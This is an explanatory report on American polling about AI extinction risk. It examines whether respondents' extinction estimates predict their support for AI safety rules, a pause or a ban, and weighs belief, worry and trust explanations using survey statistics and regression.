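# Do People's Own Estimates of AI Extinction Risk Predict Their Support for Regulation or a Pause?

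## What the polls ask, and what it takes for one answer to predict another

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill everyone, either because people lose control of the systems or because people misuse them. American pollsters have asked the public about it since at least the spring of 2023, when more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some large AI projects. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged the leading American developers to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

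Polls on the subject tend to include two kinds of question. An extinction estimate is a respondent's own answer on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Policy support is the same person's stated support for a measure such as safety rules, a slowdown, a pause or a ban. News reports usually print the two results side by side, but it takes evidence about individuals to show whether the people who fear extinction are the people who want a pause. The test is whether a person's extinction estimate helps predict that person's policy support. A further question is whether the estimate adds anything once we know how worried someone is about AI in general, or how little they trust the companies that build it.

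### Asking about extinction

Pollsters use four main forms of question. In the first, people answer with a percentage from 0 to 100, which comes closest to what a forecaster means by a probability. The other three use words, and the wording matters a good deal.

Some pollsters ask people to describe the likelihood of extinction in words. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, taken at the turn of May and June 2026, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In mid-September the London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico and had them choose between levels of risk instead. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy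 humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Opinion may have moved over the summer, and registered voters differ from adults at large. But wording probably explains part of the gap, because someone who puts the chance at one in ten can honestly call it a moderate risk without thinking it likely.

In agree-disagree items, pollsters give respondents a statement, such as the claim that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, and record how strongly they agree. Agreeing that something *could* happen is weak evidence of how likely the respondent thinks it is, and some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer gives them. Some pollsters have asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If an analyst used that question to predict policy support, the answers would be related partly because both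 measure views about policy.

The last type of question is about concern and produces the highest percentages. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites a December 2025 YouGov survey in which 77% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, a looser phrase that need not mean extinction.

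In a poll, "concerned" can mean different things. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults "How concerned, if at all, are you" that AI might end the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. A respondent could give that answer because she thinks extinction is fairly likely, because she thinks it is unlikely but so terrible that even a small chance matters, or because the subject makes her anxious even though she has no view of the odds.

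A second YouGov survey that month, of 1,000 adult citizens, gives some purchase on the difference, because it covered both likelihood and concern for nine possible causes of extinction. These are the six for which the firm gave both figures:

| Possible cause of human extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
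| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

For most causes, the share of people who think it likely to end humanity is close to the share who are concerned about it. For an act of God, the first share is 20 points higher. Many people think such an end likely but aren't concerned, perhaps because they think nothing can be done about it or see nothing to dread. So concern isn't just a measure of how likely people think an outcome is. Differences by age also suggest this. Adults under 30 were more than twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about the end of the human race from any cause (62% against 29%). That gap of 33 points compares with a gap of 17 points on whether humanity was likely to end within a decade.

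In the same survey, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general and 46% about extinction by AI, though the second is a special case of the first. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more probable than the broader event that contains it. That explanation fits if people were reporting probabilities, but if they were reporting a feeling, they made no mistake, since a vivid danger can easily frighten someone more than an abstract one.

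The 46% figure barely changed in the firm's second survey. Critics had objected that the first survey asked about concern after a question on a pause that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second survey, the firm moved the pause question to the end, let respondents say first that extinction by AI was impossible (10% did), and listed AI among the other causes of extinction.

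### Asking about policy

Poll questions cover policies ranging from those that require little sacrifice to drastic ones. Among the milder items, 91% of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents said it was important for the United States to establish AI guardrails, and 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of February and March, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, an answer that doesn't specify what more it should do. Other questions on regulation concern a particular institution, such as a new regulator.

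The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI is developing too fast. A person can hold that view without supporting any particular policy. When Quinnipiac University Poll gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing development over stopping it.

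A poll that makes people pick one option will find far fewer supporters of a pause than one that lets them approve several. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group that published the 2023 open letter, found that nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of the sample must have backed both. The strictest proposals are outright bans, such as the bill against developing superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in September 2026.

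Many policy items also contain an argument. Public First's respondents could say that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The first option gives risk as the reason for a pause, so it suits someone who fears extinction better than someone who wants a pause to protect jobs. This wording could strengthen the link between fear of extinction and support for a pause. In 2023 YouGov tested how arguments affect support by randomly assigning respondents to three versions of its pause question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned the technology leaders and their fears, and 60% when it also gave the critics' case. The firm concluded that wording had little effect. But only about 330 people saw each version, so a difference of less than seven or eight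 points could be sampling noise, and the experiment did not test whether wording changes the link between fear and support.

### What a topline leaves out

Almost every figure so far is a topline, the share of all respondents who gave each answer to one question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a typical topline report. For each question, it gives the distribution of answers for everyone, then breakdowns by party, use of AI and age. Those breakdowns are cross-tabulations, tables showing how people who gave one answer to question A answered question B. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American advocacy group, is 82 pages long and covers 1,007 likely voters. Its first table shows that men made up 48% of the whole sample, 36% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Its columns are sex, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age.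 Testing whether fear of extinction goes with support for a pause requires columns for people's answers to the extinction question.

The Public First poll shows how much depends on that missing column. The poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% favoured a pause. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that another 31% favoured continued development and 22% didn't know (the three answers on a pause add up to 101% because of rounding).

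In a group of 100 people who match those results, 63 are fearful, 37 are not, and 48 want a pause. The number who are both fearful and in favor of a pause could be as low as 11, if all 37 people who are not fearful want one, or as high as 48, if every supporter is fearful. If fear made no difference, 48% of the fearful and 48% of the others would want a pause, and about 30 people would be both fearful and in favor.

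| Case | Fearful and for a pause, share of everyone | Pause support among the fearful | Pause support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 11% | 17% | 100% |
| No link | 30% | 48% | 48% |
| Largest possible overlap | 48% | 76% | 0% |

All three rows produce the same toplines. The first is implausible, since it is hard to see why fear of extinction would make people less likely to support a pause. But even without a negative link, pause support among people who fear extinction could be anywhere from 48% to 76%, a range that runs from no relationship to the strongest one these toplines allow. The 2.2-point margin of error makes the limits slightly uncertain but does not narrow the range.

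Comparing fearful respondents with everyone else would also group people who saw little or no risk with people who were undecided. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who gave neither that answer nor a fearful one and were presumably unsure.

The Express Tribune, Landymore and Blaze Media all break both answers down by 2024 vote, but none cross-tabulates the two. Public First has both answers from each respondent, so one more table would give the true figure. The firm does post tables for other surveys, including its work on British attitudes to AI in *New Polling for Google UK* (Walkden, 2026).

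Without that table, commentators have read the overall percentages in opposite ways. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Politico's 63% and 48% in consecutive sentences, which invites readers to take the first as the reason for the second. *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a column in Talking Points Memo, treated fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels" of hostility to AI. That may be right, but the overall percentages are equally consistent with the same people holding both views.

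The Argument did publish a joint figure from its poll. In that poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. So only about 2% did both, which means that roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two, against 5% or 6% of other voters. With figures rounded to whole numbers, that difference is indistinguishable from no link. The title's "don't care" goes further than the data, because a voter with two choices may put the cost of living and health care first and still want AI companies under strict rules. The result concerns how people rank issues, which is a different outcome from policy support.

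### Correlation and regression

A correlation summarizes a cross-tabulation as one number between −1 and +1. At 0, a straight-line rule based on people's first answers doesn't help predict their second. At +1, such a rule predicts the second answer exactly, and the second rises with the first. If we score each Public First answer as 1 for being fearful or supporting a pause and 0 otherwise, the toplines are consistent with any correlation from −0.80 to +0.74.

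The upper limit falls short of 1 because the two groups differ in size, and lopsided answers can lower it further. Even if all of the 73% whom the Quinnipiac University Poll found concerned about human survival also supported independent safety standards, the correlation could be no higher than 0.66. Since 86% of the whole sample supported the standards, nearly half of the remaining 27% must have supported them too. This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when nearly everyone favours a measure and there is little disagreement left to predict.

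A correlation also takes no account of whatever else the respondents have in common. For that, analysts use regression, which finds the weighted sum of several answers that best predicts an outcome. A simple version would be

support = *a* + *b*₁ × extinction estimate + *b*₂ × worry + *b*₃ × trust + error

where worry is how concerned the respondent feels about AI and *b*₁ is the difference in support that goes with a one-point difference in the estimate between people with the same worry and the same trust. Surveys score their questions on different scales, so researchers often convert every variable to standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread. The weight then becomes a standardised coefficient. A value of 0.3 means that people one standard deviation higher on the estimate are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations higher on support, with the other predictors held constant.

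An invented example shows why this matters. Say that extinction estimates correlate at 0.40 with support for a pause, that worry correlates at 0.50 with support, and that estimates and worry correlate at 0.60 with each other. Taken alone, the estimate looks like a respectable predictor. With both in the model, its standardised coefficient is

(0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60²) ≈ 0.16

while the coefficient for worry is about 0.41. Worry by itself accounts for 25% of the variation in support, and adding the estimate raises that to about 27%. The difference is the estimate's added predictive power. Most of what the estimate seemed to predict was already there in the worry.

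### Prediction and cause

We can't tell from any of these numbers why two answers go together. Most surveys on AI are cross-sectional, meaning that each person answers all the questions at one sitting, so the data don't show which view came first. People who expect extinction may want a pause for that reason, but it is equally possible that people who already dislike AI and want it stopped choose the most alarming answer available.

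A third factor can also link the two answers even if neither influences the other. In YouGov's second survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users were also at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. Familiarity with AI may be such a factor, because it could give people opinions on both extinction and policy.

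Adding familiarity to a regression would deal with that problem, but some controls can hide a real effect. Suppose a high extinction estimate makes people worried, and worry makes them want a pause. Holding worry constant would then shrink the coefficient on the estimate towards zero, even though the estimate had led them to want a pause.

A campaign can use people's extinction estimates to decide whose doors to knock on as long as the estimates reliably predict support, whatever the reason. But if it hopes to win support by persuading people that extinction is more likely than they thought, it needs to know whether raising their estimates increases support. The best evidence for that is an experiment in which researchers shift some people's estimates, leave others' alone, and compare the two groups' views on policy.

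## Three explanations of why fear of extinction and support for limits go together

If a survey finds that people who give high extinction estimates are also more likely to support a pause on AI development, there are at least three ways to explain the result. On the belief account, people want limits because they think extinction is fairly likely. On the worry account, a general unease about AI leads people both to give high estimates and to want limits, so the estimate mostly reflects the unease. On the trust account, people want limits because they distrust AI companies and think the government can restrain them, and they would want the same limits whatever their estimates. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same person. Researchers developed them to explain attitudes to older hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides.

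### Belief: weighing a risk against the cost of reducing it

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) challenge a view they think underlies nearly all theories of choice under risk. On this view, people judge how bad each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, then combine the two judgements to reach a decision. Whether someone buys insurance, for example, depends on the size of the possible loss, its probability, the price of the policy, and the buyer's wealth and tolerance for risk.

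Support for limits on AI could follow the same logic. The public gives up something, such as cheaper services or faster medical research, and in return faces a smaller chance of disaster. A person who thinks this way supports a measure if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

where *p* is her extinction estimate, *L* is how bad she thinks extinction would be, *r* is the share of the risk she thinks the measure would remove, and *C* is what she thinks the measure would cost. Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives a threshold: she supports the measure if her estimate is higher than *C* ÷ (*L* × *r*).

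Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 1, and the measure removes a quarter of the risk. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (100 × 0.25), or 4%. A person who says 20% expects the measure to prevent 5 units of loss and cause 1, and a person who says 60% expects it to prevent 15, so both should support it. The rule therefore predicts that support jumps at a low risk estimate and differs little between people who say 20% and people who say 60%. Many people's thresholds would be even lower, because a hundredth of the badness of extinction is a very large loss to expect from a set of safety rules.

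A correlation can easily understate a threshold relationship like this one. Suppose ten people have estimates of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90%, and each supports the measure only if their estimate is at least 5%. The correlation between estimate and support is only 0.58. Among the seven people at 5% or above, a higher estimate doesn't predict more support, because all seven support the measure. An analyst could report a modest link, or none, in a population where the estimates fully determine support.

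Real people wouldn't share one threshold, because they disagree about the other quantities. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might put *L* at 10,000, which would lower her threshold to 0.04%. Someone who thinks foreign developers would continue anyway might put *r* at zero, and then no estimate would make him support an American pause. Someone who wants rules for other reasons, such as protecting jobs or children, sees a net benefit where others see a net harm, and would support them even with an estimate of zero. These differences weaken the link between estimates and support, and they make support rise gradually with the estimate instead of jumping at a single threshold.

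Cost matters even when the danger is obvious. The philosopher Wolff points out that a speed limit of 10 miles an hour would virtually eliminate fatal road accidents, an example of the absurd results of reducing risk as far as is technically possible. The same consideration means that the threshold should vary between policies. These figures are invented, with *L* still at 100:

| Measure | Share of risk removed | Cost | Lowest estimate that justifies support |
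|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | 25% | 1 | 4% |
| Temporary pause | 30% | 6 | 20% |
| Permanent ban | 80% | 40 | 50% |

People who put the risk of extinction from AI at 30% and people who put it at 60% would agree about safety rules and a pause but disagree about a ban. A survey that asked only about safety rules would miss that difference.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) apply a version of the belief account to AI in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They argue that people support regulation when they perceive harm, and they cite studies in which people who were more concerned about the environment were more willing to back taxes, subsidies and energy bans. In their own survey of 1,099 US adults, a perceived risk index that included an extinction item predicted support for slowing or banning advanced AI. But much of the research they cite measured concern rather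 than perceived likelihood. YouGov's figures on acts of God showed that the two are not the same, so those studies fit the worry account about as well.

*Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?* (1999), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, gives better support. It cites an extensive literature in which both the probability and the severity of a harm influence what people do to protect themselves, and in which perceived risk strongly predicts how much people want the risk reduced.

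Lund, Nordfjærn and Rundmo's study of transport risks fits the belief account less well. Adults aged 18 to 30 gave higher probabilities of accidents in private transport than people over 50 did and worried more about injury, yet they demanded less action to reduce the risk. The belief account could explain this if stricter driving rules burden young people more, which may be true. But the account can explain almost any pattern if nobody measures the burdens and benefits respondents expect from a policy.

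### Worry: reading the estimate off a feeling

Few people have ever tried to work out the odds that AI will kill everyone, so when an interviewer asks, they may go by how they feel about AI. Psychologists call this feeling affect, which *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines as a sense, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. The affect heuristic is the mental shortcut of using that sense to answer a harder question.

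Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested the shortcut on people's ratings of the risks and benefits of various hazards. Very dangerous activities tend to bring large benefits, because otherwise society would forbid them. But people tend to see things they like as safe and useful, and things they dislike as dangerous and of little use. If both ratings come from one feeling, this pattern should be stronger when people have little time to think.

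The researchers asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half of them had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the others had as long as they liked. For each item, the researchers correlated the risk ratings with the benefit ratings across people. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

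In a second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read short passages about either the risks or the benefits, and then rated the technologies again. A passage on nuclear power's safety record lowered the technology's average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale and raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't mention any benefits. Among individual students, the passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as the theory predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time. A later replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit.

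Neither of the original experiments involved probabilities or policy views, so applying them to extinction estimates requires a further inference. *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, a later account of the same theory, says that affect may serve as a cue for probability judgements, among other judgements. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, Johnson and Tversky found that people who had just read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for causes of death such as floods and disease than people who had read happy ones. This suggests that such estimates at least partly reflect mood.

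Loewenstein and colleagues also argue that feelings about a risk can differ from beliefs about it, and that when the two conflict, behaviour often follows the feelings. Many people fear flying even though they know crashes are rare. Feelings respond largely to a mental image of the outcome, and that image changes little with the odds.

In several of the studies they review, volunteers waited for a possible electric shock. Signs of anxiety, such as a faster heart rate, rose with the expected strength of the shock but didn't depend on its probability, unless that probability was zero. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid losing $20, and the answers were $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a brief but painful shock, people would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. By the expected-loss rule, someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain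 shock should pay about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of one.

Vividness also matters. In another study, people offered more for flight insurance covering death from terrorism than for insurance covering death from any cause, which includes terrorism. YouGov's figures on AI and on extinction in general show the same pattern.

If people respond to extinction as they do to the shock, support for limits should jump as soon as someone thinks extinction is possible, then barely rise. The expected-loss rule gives almost the same curve for a measure with small downsides, so a jump at a low probability wouldn't show which account is right. It would help more to compare where the jump occurs for different measures. If people weigh risks against downsides, it should occur at a higher probability for a ban than for safety rules. If they react to the mere possibility of extinction, it should occur close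 to zero for both.

Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine being in a taxi with a drunk driver. Students who expected to be more worried than the average student also tended to think they were more likely than average to get out, with a correlation of 0.58. But the researchers didn't ask how likely the students thought a crash was, so we can't tell whether worry or belief would have made them get out. A study of insurance comes closer to separating the two. People who had been through a flood or an earthquake, or knew someone who had, were more likely to buy insurance, even when researchers held constant how likely they thought another disaster was.

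Weber and Hsee, however, asked people how much they would pay for risky investments and how worried they would feel while waiting for the outcome, and found that the prices varied with the odds much more than the worry did. But those participants were told the odds. Hogarth and Kunreuther found that people deciding whether to buy protection such as a warranty ignored the chance of a breakdown unless someone gave them the figure, and talked about peace of mind instead. Pollsters don't give respondents the odds of extinction, but asking for a percentage just before asking about a pause may prompt people to use a number they would otherwise have ignored.

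### Severity: the argument that the odds hardly matter

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg also gave probability a smaller role in people's demand for action, but he didn't think emotion was the reason. For *Consequences of perceived risk* (1999), he asked people to rate everyday risks, such as catching a cold, alongside risks that could kill them. They rated some of the trivial risks at least as high as the fatal ones. He concluded that people's risk ratings mostly follow the probability of harm, whereas their demand for action mostly follows its severity. *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) adds that probability doesn't matter much "beyond a certain, quite low, threshold value". He notes that some opponents of nuclear power reasoned this way in the 1970s, objecting to any risk, however small.

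This explanation differs from the worry account. *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (Sjöberg, 1992) rejects the idea that the public generally reacts in a highly emotional or phobic way. A decade later, Sjöberg suggested that dread is probably a result of perceiving a high risk rather than the cause of that perception.

For extinction, his view is hard to tell apart from the belief account. Extinction is about as severe as a harm can be, and when *L* is very large, the expected-loss rule also gives a threshold near zero. Both then imply that what matters about the extinction estimate is mainly whether people think extinction is possible. If nearly everyone is over the threshold except the 10% of YouGov's respondents who called extinction by AI impossible, most disagreement about limits must come from something other than the estimate.

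Slovic argued in a 1999 reply to Sjöberg that peculiarities in the design of Sjöberg's studies explain why they contradict the rest of the literature. Another reason not to apply these studies directly to AI is that severity varies much more in a study that covers both colds and fatal hazards, so it can strongly predict what people want done. In a poll on AI extinction, everyone judges the same outcome, so severity hardly varies between respondents, while their estimates of the probability of extinction vary a great deal.

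Sjöberg also found that people who think of risk mainly in terms of consequences tend to rate risks as larger than people who think mainly of probability. So a respondent may call AI a "significant risk" to humanity because extinction would be terrible, even if she thinks it unlikely. For technologies people feel unable to control, Sjöberg reports that support for government action depends more on the risk they see to themselves than on the risk to people in general. Extinction questions are about humanity and often give no date, so someone who expects extinction in 200 years could give a high estimate and see no danger to herself. A question about whether AI will kill the respondent might therefore predict policy support better than a question about extinction.

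Sjöberg also criticises the use of averages in this field. Slovic and others had explained 60% or more of the variation in perceived risk by analysing each hazard's average rating, but the figure is about 20% for individuals. The time-pressure experiment has the same gap. Average risk and benefit ratings for the 23 items correlated at −0.80 under time pressure, compared with an average correlation of −0.37 across individuals. A theory that predicts averages well may therefore be much worse at predicting one respondent's answers.

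### Trust: who is in charge, and who can restrain them

People who can't assess a technology themselves may judge the people who run it instead. *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines social trust as the willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine or public safety. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) proposed that trust determines how risky a hazard seems when people know little about it and makes no difference when they know it well. In their test with 91 participants, trust did matter where knowledge was lacking. Nobody has experience of human extinction and few people know how AI companies test their systems, so on this theory trust should strongly influence extinction estimates.

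*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* suggests how distrust could affect a person's probability estimate. For a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a company's engineers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. A respondent thinks there is a 20% chance that they are badly mistaken, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they are. Her own estimate should then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 11%. Almost all of this comes from her doubts about the engineers, and the same doubts give her a reason to want outside rules.

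In this example, her estimate and her policy support go together because both come from distrust. But distrust can also lead people to support regulation without fearing extinction. Someone who thinks AI companies put profit before safety may want them supervised because of privacy, fraud or jobs. Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* attributes conflicts over managing risk to participatory democracy and to technological and social changes that steadily destroy trust, rather than to public ignorance or irrationality.

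Bullock and colleagues separate trust in companies from trust in government because they expect the two to have opposite effects. People who trust an industry see less need for the state to intervene, and Bullock and colleagues cite research in which people who trusted industry less were more supportive of rules on fossil fuels. Trust in government should raise support, since people have little reason to back a rule they think officials can't enforce. The strongest supporters of regulation should therefore be people who distrust companies and trust the government.

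Simple correlations can hide the link between trust in government and support for limits, because people who trust government also tend to trust companies. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, trust in government was almost uncorrelated with support for a slowdown (−0.05) or a ban (−0.01), but it predicted more support for both when they held trust in companies and in AI itself constant. Their measure of trust in government also relied heavily on whether people thought governments had the power to regulate AI. That is close to *r* in the expected-loss rule, the share of the risk a policy would remove, so a positive result for trust in government could also support the belief account.

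Sjöberg doubts that trust matters much, reporting that it typically explains only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk, a correlation of about 0.3. A 1999 study by Siegrist found a much stronger relationship, but Sjöberg attributes this to measuring trust and risk with similar agree-disagree items. He also describes two small Swedish communities that voted against further studies for a possible nuclear waste repository. Some residents didn't want the waste even though they didn't really distrust the industry, the experts or the authorities. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, accepts that researchers have often questioned the importance of trust, and argues that the form of trust matters too.

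The 10% figure concerns whether trust predicts perceived risk, and leaves open whether trust predicts support for rules. Distrustful people can be more likely to support rules even if they see no more danger than anyone else. The Swedish case is more of a problem, because people there opposed a project without distrusting those in charge of it. Sjöberg's explanation is that people may distrust science, meaning they believe it doesn't have all the answers, and he finds that this belief matters more than distrust of experts or organisations. The distinction could matter a good deal for AI, because people who distrust particular companies have a reason to want them supervised, while people who doubt that anyone understands the technology have a reason to oppose building it.

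### Where the predictions differ

Holding worry constant is a better test of the worry account than of the belief account. If estimates still predict support among equally worried people, that is evidence against the worry account, unless the survey measured worry so crudely that the estimates reflect differences in worry it missed. If the link disappears, the belief account may still be right, because beliefs can produce worry, as Loewenstein and colleagues accept. Holding trust constant raises a similar problem, since someone who concludes that AI is likely to kill everyone may stop trusting the companies as a result.

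Comparing policies helps because it doesn't require separating these feelings and beliefs within one person. On the belief account, support for a measure depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. A rule on AI-generated advertising wouldn't reduce that risk, so a high estimate is no reason to support it. Someone who simply dislikes AI might well support it anyway. A distrustful person's support should depend on whom the measure restrains and who enforces it.

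Experiments that change people's estimates also need careful interpretation. If most people's estimates are already above their threshold for supporting safety rules, raising the average estimate from 20% to 40% would not change support for those rules, even if the belief account were true. A message that raises estimates will usually frighten people as well, so a rise in support wouldn't rule out the worry account unless researchers also measured worry. The table shows the predictions of each account in its pure form.

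| Test | Belief account | Worry account | Trust account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry held constant | Estimates still predict support, unless they work entirely through worry | Estimates add little or nothing | Some link may remain, because distrust raises both estimates and support |
| Trust held constant | Estimates still predict support | Estimates still predict support, because worry still lies behind both | Estimates add little or nothing |
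| Different policies | The threshold rises with cost and falls with the share of risk removed; no link for measures unrelated to extinction | Similar link for any measure against AI, including those unrelated to extinction | Support depends on whom the measure restrains and whether people trust the enforcer |
| Estimates changed | Support changes among people who cross their threshold | Support changes only if worry changes too | Support changes only if trust changes too |

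## Whether extinction expectations predict support once worry and expected harm are held constant

On the worry account, a person's extinction estimate should tell us little about her policy views once we know how worried she is. The most direct test of this is an early survey that Elsey and Moss (2023) describe in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They ran it for the American think tank Rethink Priorities on 14 April 2023, the same month as YouGov's two surveys. They recruited 2,523 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 2,444 who answered the questions and passed two attention checks. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so people with strong feelings about AI had no special reason to sign up.

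Because YouGov's word "concerned" was ambiguous, Elsey and Moss asked about likelihood and worry separately, and also asked whether AI would do more good or harm overall.

| Question | Estimated answers of all US adults |
|---|---|
| A pause on certain kinds of AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral, 4% don't know |
| A federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines | 70% yes, 21% no, 9% don't know |
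| Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects on oneself and society | 72% only a little or not at all, 28% a fair amount or more |
| Whether AI will do more good or more harm | 48% more good, 31% more harm, 19% an even balance, 2% no opinion |
| AI causing human extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| AI causing human extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |

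The time limits probably lowered the extinction figures, since 44% of YouGov's respondents thought extinction by AI at least somewhat likely when the question gave no date. Some people may also hide such beliefs. When Elsey and Moss asked respondents how many other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, the average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. Elsey and Moss point out that respondents may have overestimated. But if some did hide their views, their answers would predict policy support less well than their real beliefs would.

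### How the model separates the answers

To get national figures, Elsey and Moss adjusted the answers to match the make-up of the US population. To estimate how the answers were related, they fitted separate regressions to the respondents' data. Each regression included answers about AI along with age, race, sex, region, education, income and party.

Controlling for age matters because the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, yet the belief that AI was at all likely to cause extinction became less common with age. A simple correlation across all ages would therefore make the link between extinction estimates and support look weaker than it is among people of the same age.

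Worded answers have an order but no fixed spacing. The step from "not at all likely" to "slightly likely" might matter much more for someone's policy views than the step from "moderately" to "highly likely". Elsey and Moss allowed for this with what statisticians call monotonic effects. They assumed only that support moves in one direction as the answers rise, and estimated the size of each step from the data. For someone whose answer is *k* steps above the lowest, the extinction question then adds

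*b* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ)

to predicted support. Here *b* is the whole difference between the lowest and the highest answer, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of that difference that belong to each step, which add up to 1. If support jumps as soon as someone thinks extinction is possible and then levels off, *s*₁ is close to 1. If every step matters equally, the shares are equal. This is a fairer test of the belief account than an ordinary correlation, which understates a relationship with a threshold.

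The regressions were Bayesian, so the result for each *b* is a range of values, each with a probability. An association is convincing when nearly all of the total probability lies on one side of zero.

Elsey and Moss then used the weights to predict support at each possible extinction answer. To isolate the extinction question, they set every other answer about AI to the sample's median (middle) answer and averaged the predictions across the demographic groups. The median respondent worried little or not at all and, judging by the national figures, expected roughly as much good as harm. The prediction at the top of the extinction scale is therefore for someone who thinks AI is very likely to wipe out humanity, hardly worries about it, and expects the good and the harm to balance. There can't be many such people, so that end of the curve depends heavily on the assumption that extinction estimates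 relate to support in the same way for them as for everyone else.

### A pause and a regulator

Among people with the same level of worry and the same view of whether AI would do more good or harm, those who gave higher estimates of extinction within 50 years were more likely to support a pause. Worry and expected harm each predicted support too, and people who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. It is harder to say how much the extinction estimates added, because Elsey and Moss show the effects in charts and describe only their direction in the text. They also don't report how much less accurately they could have predicted support without the extinction question.

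The results for an FDA-like regulator were weaker. People who expected more good than harm from AI were again more likely to oppose it. Those who worried more or gave higher extinction estimates tended to be more supportive, but Elsey and Moss call these associations "not robust", presumably because the plausible values for them included zero.

That does not show there is no link, because a ceiling effect may have hidden one. If everyone in the 22% who thought extinction at least moderately likely wanted the agency, then 62% of everyone else must have wanted it, since 70% of the public did. The largest possible gap is therefore 38 points. The same calculation for a pause gives 100% against 37%, a gap of 63 points.

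Not every study finds that people who expect AI to be beneficial oppose regulating it. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, an earlier survey of 3,524 US adults, found that perceived benefit predicted attitudes to using AI but not to governing it. The survey also measured cultural values, including general scepticism about technology, and these may have accounted for some of what a question about benefits would otherwise predict.

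### Good against harm as a catch-all

Elsey and Moss fitted a further model with worry as the outcome. Expecting more harm than good was strongly associated with worry, more so than the extinction estimate was. They suggest that harms such as job loss may be easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may dwell on such harms more because they feel they can do something about them. Alternatively, they suggest, the question about good and harm may measure how good or bad people think AI is overall, which covers many more concerns than extinction.

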